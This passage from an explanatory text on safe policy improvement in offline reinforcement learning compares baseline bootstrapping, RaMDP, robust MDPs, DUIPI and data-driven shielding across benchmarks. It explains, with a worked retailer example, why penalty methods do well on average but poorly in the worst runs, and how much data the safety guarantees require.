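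Both problems suit a method that can change the baseline in some states and keep it in others. The baselines are sensible but simplified, and the energy data are dense in some states and sparse in others. The approximate algorithm also favoured the energy baseline without a statistical reason, as an earlier section explained.

There are too few runs to establish reliability. If a method produced a disastrous policy from one data set in a hundred, 40 runs would include no such failure about two times in three, and five runs would include none 95% of the time.

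### Comparisons with baseline bootstrapping

Later studies used far more runs and reported the 1%-CVaR, the average result over the worst 1% of runs. A method that is safe with 95% probability may still have a 1%-CVaR far below the baseline.

Two of the three main comparisons came from the group that invented baseline bootstrapping. Laroche and colleagues used the five-by-five grid described earlier and a generator of random MDPs, with 100,000 runs on each. A random MDP has 50 states according to the main text and 25 according to the appendix. Each of its four actions leads to four possible next states, and the only reward is for reaching a goal that is hard to get to. A parameter η sets the strength of the baseline:

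ρ(π_B) = η · (best return) + (1−η) · (return of random actions)

The researchers build the baseline by starting from the optimal action values and adding randomness. Copying such a baseline is often a good choice, so this setup favours bootstrapping.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* reduces this advantage by adding a second, easier goal after the baseline has been fixed. This change favors methods that depart from the baseline, including the paper's own softer form of bootstrapping.

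*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* uses the same random MDPs with the extra goal and Wet-Chicken, with 10,000 runs on each. It is the only one of the three comparisons that includes DUIPI. Steffen Udluft, one of its authors, helped develop both DUIPI and the two-dimensional Wet-Chicken problem. The baseline for Wet-Chicken paddles to the middle of the river and tries to stay there, taking a random action 10% of the time. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random actions and 43.1 for the best policy. This is about 0.4 on the scale of η, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

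| Benchmark | Best on average | Best in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid (2019) | RaMDP and a looser form of bootstrapping | Looser bootstrapping |
| Random MDPs, η = 0.1 (2019) | Estimated model and RaMDP | Estimated model and RaMDP |
| Random MDPs, η = 0.9 (2019) | Looser bootstrapping, then RaMDP | Bootstrapping methods |
| Random MDPs with extra goal, η = 0.9 (2019) | Estimated model and RaMDP | Soft bootstrapping |
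| Random MDPs with extra goal, η = 0.9 (2022) | Methods that penalize values | Soft bootstrapping with little data, DUIPI with much |
| Wet-Chicken (2022) | RaMDP | Soft bootstrapping |

The looser form of bootstrapping lets the new policy take a poorly sampled action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Neither this form nor the most successful soft variant in the 2022 comparison, a heuristic introduced in that same paper, has a safety proof.

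**Robust MDPs** did badly throughout, so the 2022 comparison left them out. Laroche and colleagues tried ten confidence settings on the grid, from δ = 0.05 to δ = 1, and the results hardly changed. Going from 95% confidence to none reduces the error function by only about 6%, so δ, unlike κ or ξ, gives the user almost no control over how cautious the method is.

The tuned RaMDP did well on average in every tabular benchmark except one. The exception was the grid data that Laroche and colleagues collected with uniformly random actions, where it was no better than solving the estimated model. This fits the earlier observation that equal penalties leave the ranking of policies unchanged, since random actions spread the samples more evenly over the actions in each state.

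The reported sensitivity to κ is hard to interpret. On random MDPs with the extra goal, the 2019 paper found that the RaMDP policy stopped heading for the goal once κ was 0.0035 or more. The 2022 comparison selected κ = 0.05, about 14 times as large, on what it describes as the same benchmark. The two implementations probably scaled the penalty differently, so a company cannot simply copy κ from a paper.

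The RaMDP failed on a task with continuous states, in which a helicopter has to land near a target. The methods used neural networks here and estimated the number of samples from the distance between states. Laroche and colleagues tried eight values of κ up to 0.1, and the RaMDP stayed far below the baseline with all of them. Their range may have been too low, because rewards on this task go up to 10 and the best κ for Wet-Chicken was 2. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* reports that, at their best settings, both forms of bootstrapping had a higher average in their worst 10% of runs than the baseline had overall.

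**DUIPI**'s results depended on the problem. On random MDPs with plenty of data, it had the best 1%-CVaR of all the methods. On Wet-Chicken its results were weak, which *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* attributes to poor variance estimates. Udluft helped develop both DUIPI and Wet-Chicken, which makes this result more credible.

The paper also modifies DUIPI, because the original version sometimes chose actions absent from the data. The original version's prior gives such an action a plausible value and a moderate variance, so a small ξ does not rule it out. The modified version avoids untried actions where possible and did much better.

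The best values of ξ were 0.1 for random MDPs and 0.5 for Wet-Chicken. Even if the normal distribution were exact, a true value would exceed the lower limit only 54% and 69% of the time, respectively, so these settings provide almost no assurance.

None of the three comparisons includes the regret objective, exact or approximate. The only test of it against these alternatives is by Petrik and colleagues.

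### Why the tuned penalty is good on average but unsafe

The retailer's telephone calls show how the RaMDP can perform well on average but very badly in the worst case. Suppose the retailer has telephoned exactly two customers in each of ten states. As before, a reminder is worth 5 and has 1,000 recorded cases, while the true value of a call is 2 because it succeeds a fifth of the time.

At κ = 6, the reminder's adjusted value is 4.8. If one of the two calls succeeded, the call's adjusted value is 5 − 4.2 = 0.8, so the retailer keeps the reminder. If both succeeded, the call's value is 10 − 4.2 = 5.8, so the retailer switches to calls and loses 3 per customer. This has a 4% chance of happening in each state. With one customer in each of the ten states, the expected total loss is only 1.2.

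Suppose that in some other states the baseline sends reminders even though a discount is worth 6.5 and has 100 recorded cases. The RaMDP almost always finds these improvements and gains 1.5 from each. A weak baseline might leave six such improvements to find, and a strong baseline only one.

| | Weak baseline | Strong baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in return | +7.8 | +0.3 |
| Average change over the worst 1% of data sets | +1.0 | −6.5 |

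The penalty leads to the same mistakes in both columns, but when the baseline is weak, gains elsewhere make up for them. More data would nearly eliminate the mistakes. With twenty calls in a state instead of two, at least 13 would have to succeed to mislead the retailer, which happens in fewer than one in 50,000 data sets.

Baseline bootstrapping with a threshold of 20 samples would ignore the calls and adopt the discounts, so it would get the gains without the losses. But if the discounts had only 16 recorded cases, bootstrapping would ignore them too. The RaMDP would still adopt a discount whose estimate was close to its true value, since its value after the penalty, 6.5 − 1.5 = 5.0, is more than 4.8. This helps explain why penalties often do better on average and bootstrapping does better in the worst runs.

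The scale of the random benchmark also makes failures with strong baselines look larger, because it divides the change in return by the distance between the baseline and the optimum. This distance is one ninth as large at η = 0.9 as at η = 0.1, so the same loss looks nine times as large. The scale does not affect whether a policy counts as worse than the baseline.

### How much data the guarantees need

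The settings that worked well in these benchmarks are far from those the proofs require. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* therefore repeated the Wet-Chicken experiment with settings that make the guarantees meaningful. The baseline was more random this time and had a return of 29.5.

The paper calculates that baseline bootstrapping needs a threshold of 1,832,114 samples per state-action pair to guarantee a loss of no more than 8. This figure matches the formula only for δ = 0.95, which means 5% confidence. At the intended δ of 0.05, the threshold is about 2.07 million, whereas the threshold that performed best in the benchmark was 7. The problem has 125 state-action pairs, so even evenly spread data would have to contain about 260 million observations before the method could change the policy everywhere.

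The experiment left out baseline bootstrapping for this reason. It compared DUIPI at ξ = 2.33, which corresponds to 99% confidence, with a soft form of bootstrapping modified to be provably safe. It ran the soft method with each of two error bounds, one from Hoeffding's inequality and one that also uses the variance of the returns. The table shows the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs. The soft method's guaranteed return was 21.5 in every case.

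| Steps in the data | Soft method, Hoeffding | Soft method, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The soft method's guarantee does not improve with more data, because the user fixes the permitted loss in advance, here at 8, and additional data only allow larger changes to the policy. The method can therefore never guarantee an improvement. Halving the permitted loss raised the guarantee to 25.5 but, with the variance-based bound, lowered the 1%-CVaR at a million steps from 35.4 to 33.2.

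With up to 50,000 steps of data, DUIPI only removed the random actions from the baseline. Its lower bound reached the baseline's return at 100,000 steps, or 800 per state-action pair on average, and far exceeded it at 500,000. This is much less data than bootstrapping needs, but DUIPI's bound is approximate. A 99% bound could fail in about 100 of 10,000 runs, but DUIPI's held in all of them, so it was conservative on this problem.

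Robust MDPs also needed a lot of data to become useful. With its safety test, the robust method of Laroche and colleagues always returned the baseline when it had fewer than 50,000 trajectories from the five-by-five grid. The baseline's return of 0.4 implies that a trajectory averages about 18 steps or more, so even 900,000 transitions were not enough for a problem with 25 states.

A company that cannot write down its baseline needs still more data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* proves that estimating the baseline from N trajectories adds

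2R_max/(1−γ) · √( (3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

to the permitted shortfall and 2δ′ to the probability of failure. For the retailer's 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, this adds 5.0 with 10,000 trajectories. About 250,000 trajectories would reduce it to 1. In practice, the paper found that using an estimated baseline cost little performance.

### Shielding against unsafe states

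In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues combined baseline bootstrapping with a shield, which restricts unsafe actions. Earlier probabilistic shields needed a reliable model of the process, but this one uses only the data and some prior knowledge. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

The method first gives each possible transition an interval around its estimated probability. With δ_T as the permitted failure probability for one transition, the interval extends in both directions by

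√( log(2/δ_T) / (2N(x,a)) )

If each of the retailer's 100 state-action pairs can lead to four known states, there are 400 possible transitions. At an overall δ of 0.05, the margin is 22 percentage points with 100 samples and 7 with 1,000. The L1 set allowed errors of 35 and 11 points. The intervals are narrower mainly because the retailer knows which transitions are possible.

For each action, the method then computes the worst-case probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It blocks actions for which this probability is below a threshold θ. Suppose the unsafe state is a formal complaint, the target is a renewed contract, and 3% of recorded calls have led to a complaint. If every customer who doesn't complain can still be persuaded to renew, the worst-case probability for a call is 75% with 100 recorded calls and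 90% with 1,000. At θ = 0.85, the method blocks calls when it has 100 records and allows them when it has 1,000.

Baseline bootstrapping then chooses a policy from the actions the shield allows. The worst case determines only which actions are available, and the estimated model is used to choose the ones that seem best. This avoids the main weakness of robust MDPs, which apply the worst case to every reward. The improvement guarantee applies within the shielded problem.

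The shield evaluates each state separately, without counting risks already taken. Suppose a call has a 3% chance of causing a complaint and otherwise changes nothing. The shield allows the call every month, because it calculates the risk as if the safest behaviour, making no more calls, would follow. But calling every month for a year has a 31% chance of causing a complaint.

Galesloot and colleagues compared bootstrapping with and without the shield on four benchmarks. In most cases the shield prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce. The shielded version was also given the unsafe states and the possible transitions, which ordinary bootstrapping does not use. This prior knowledge probably explains part of the shield's advantage, since such knowledge matters most when there are few samples.
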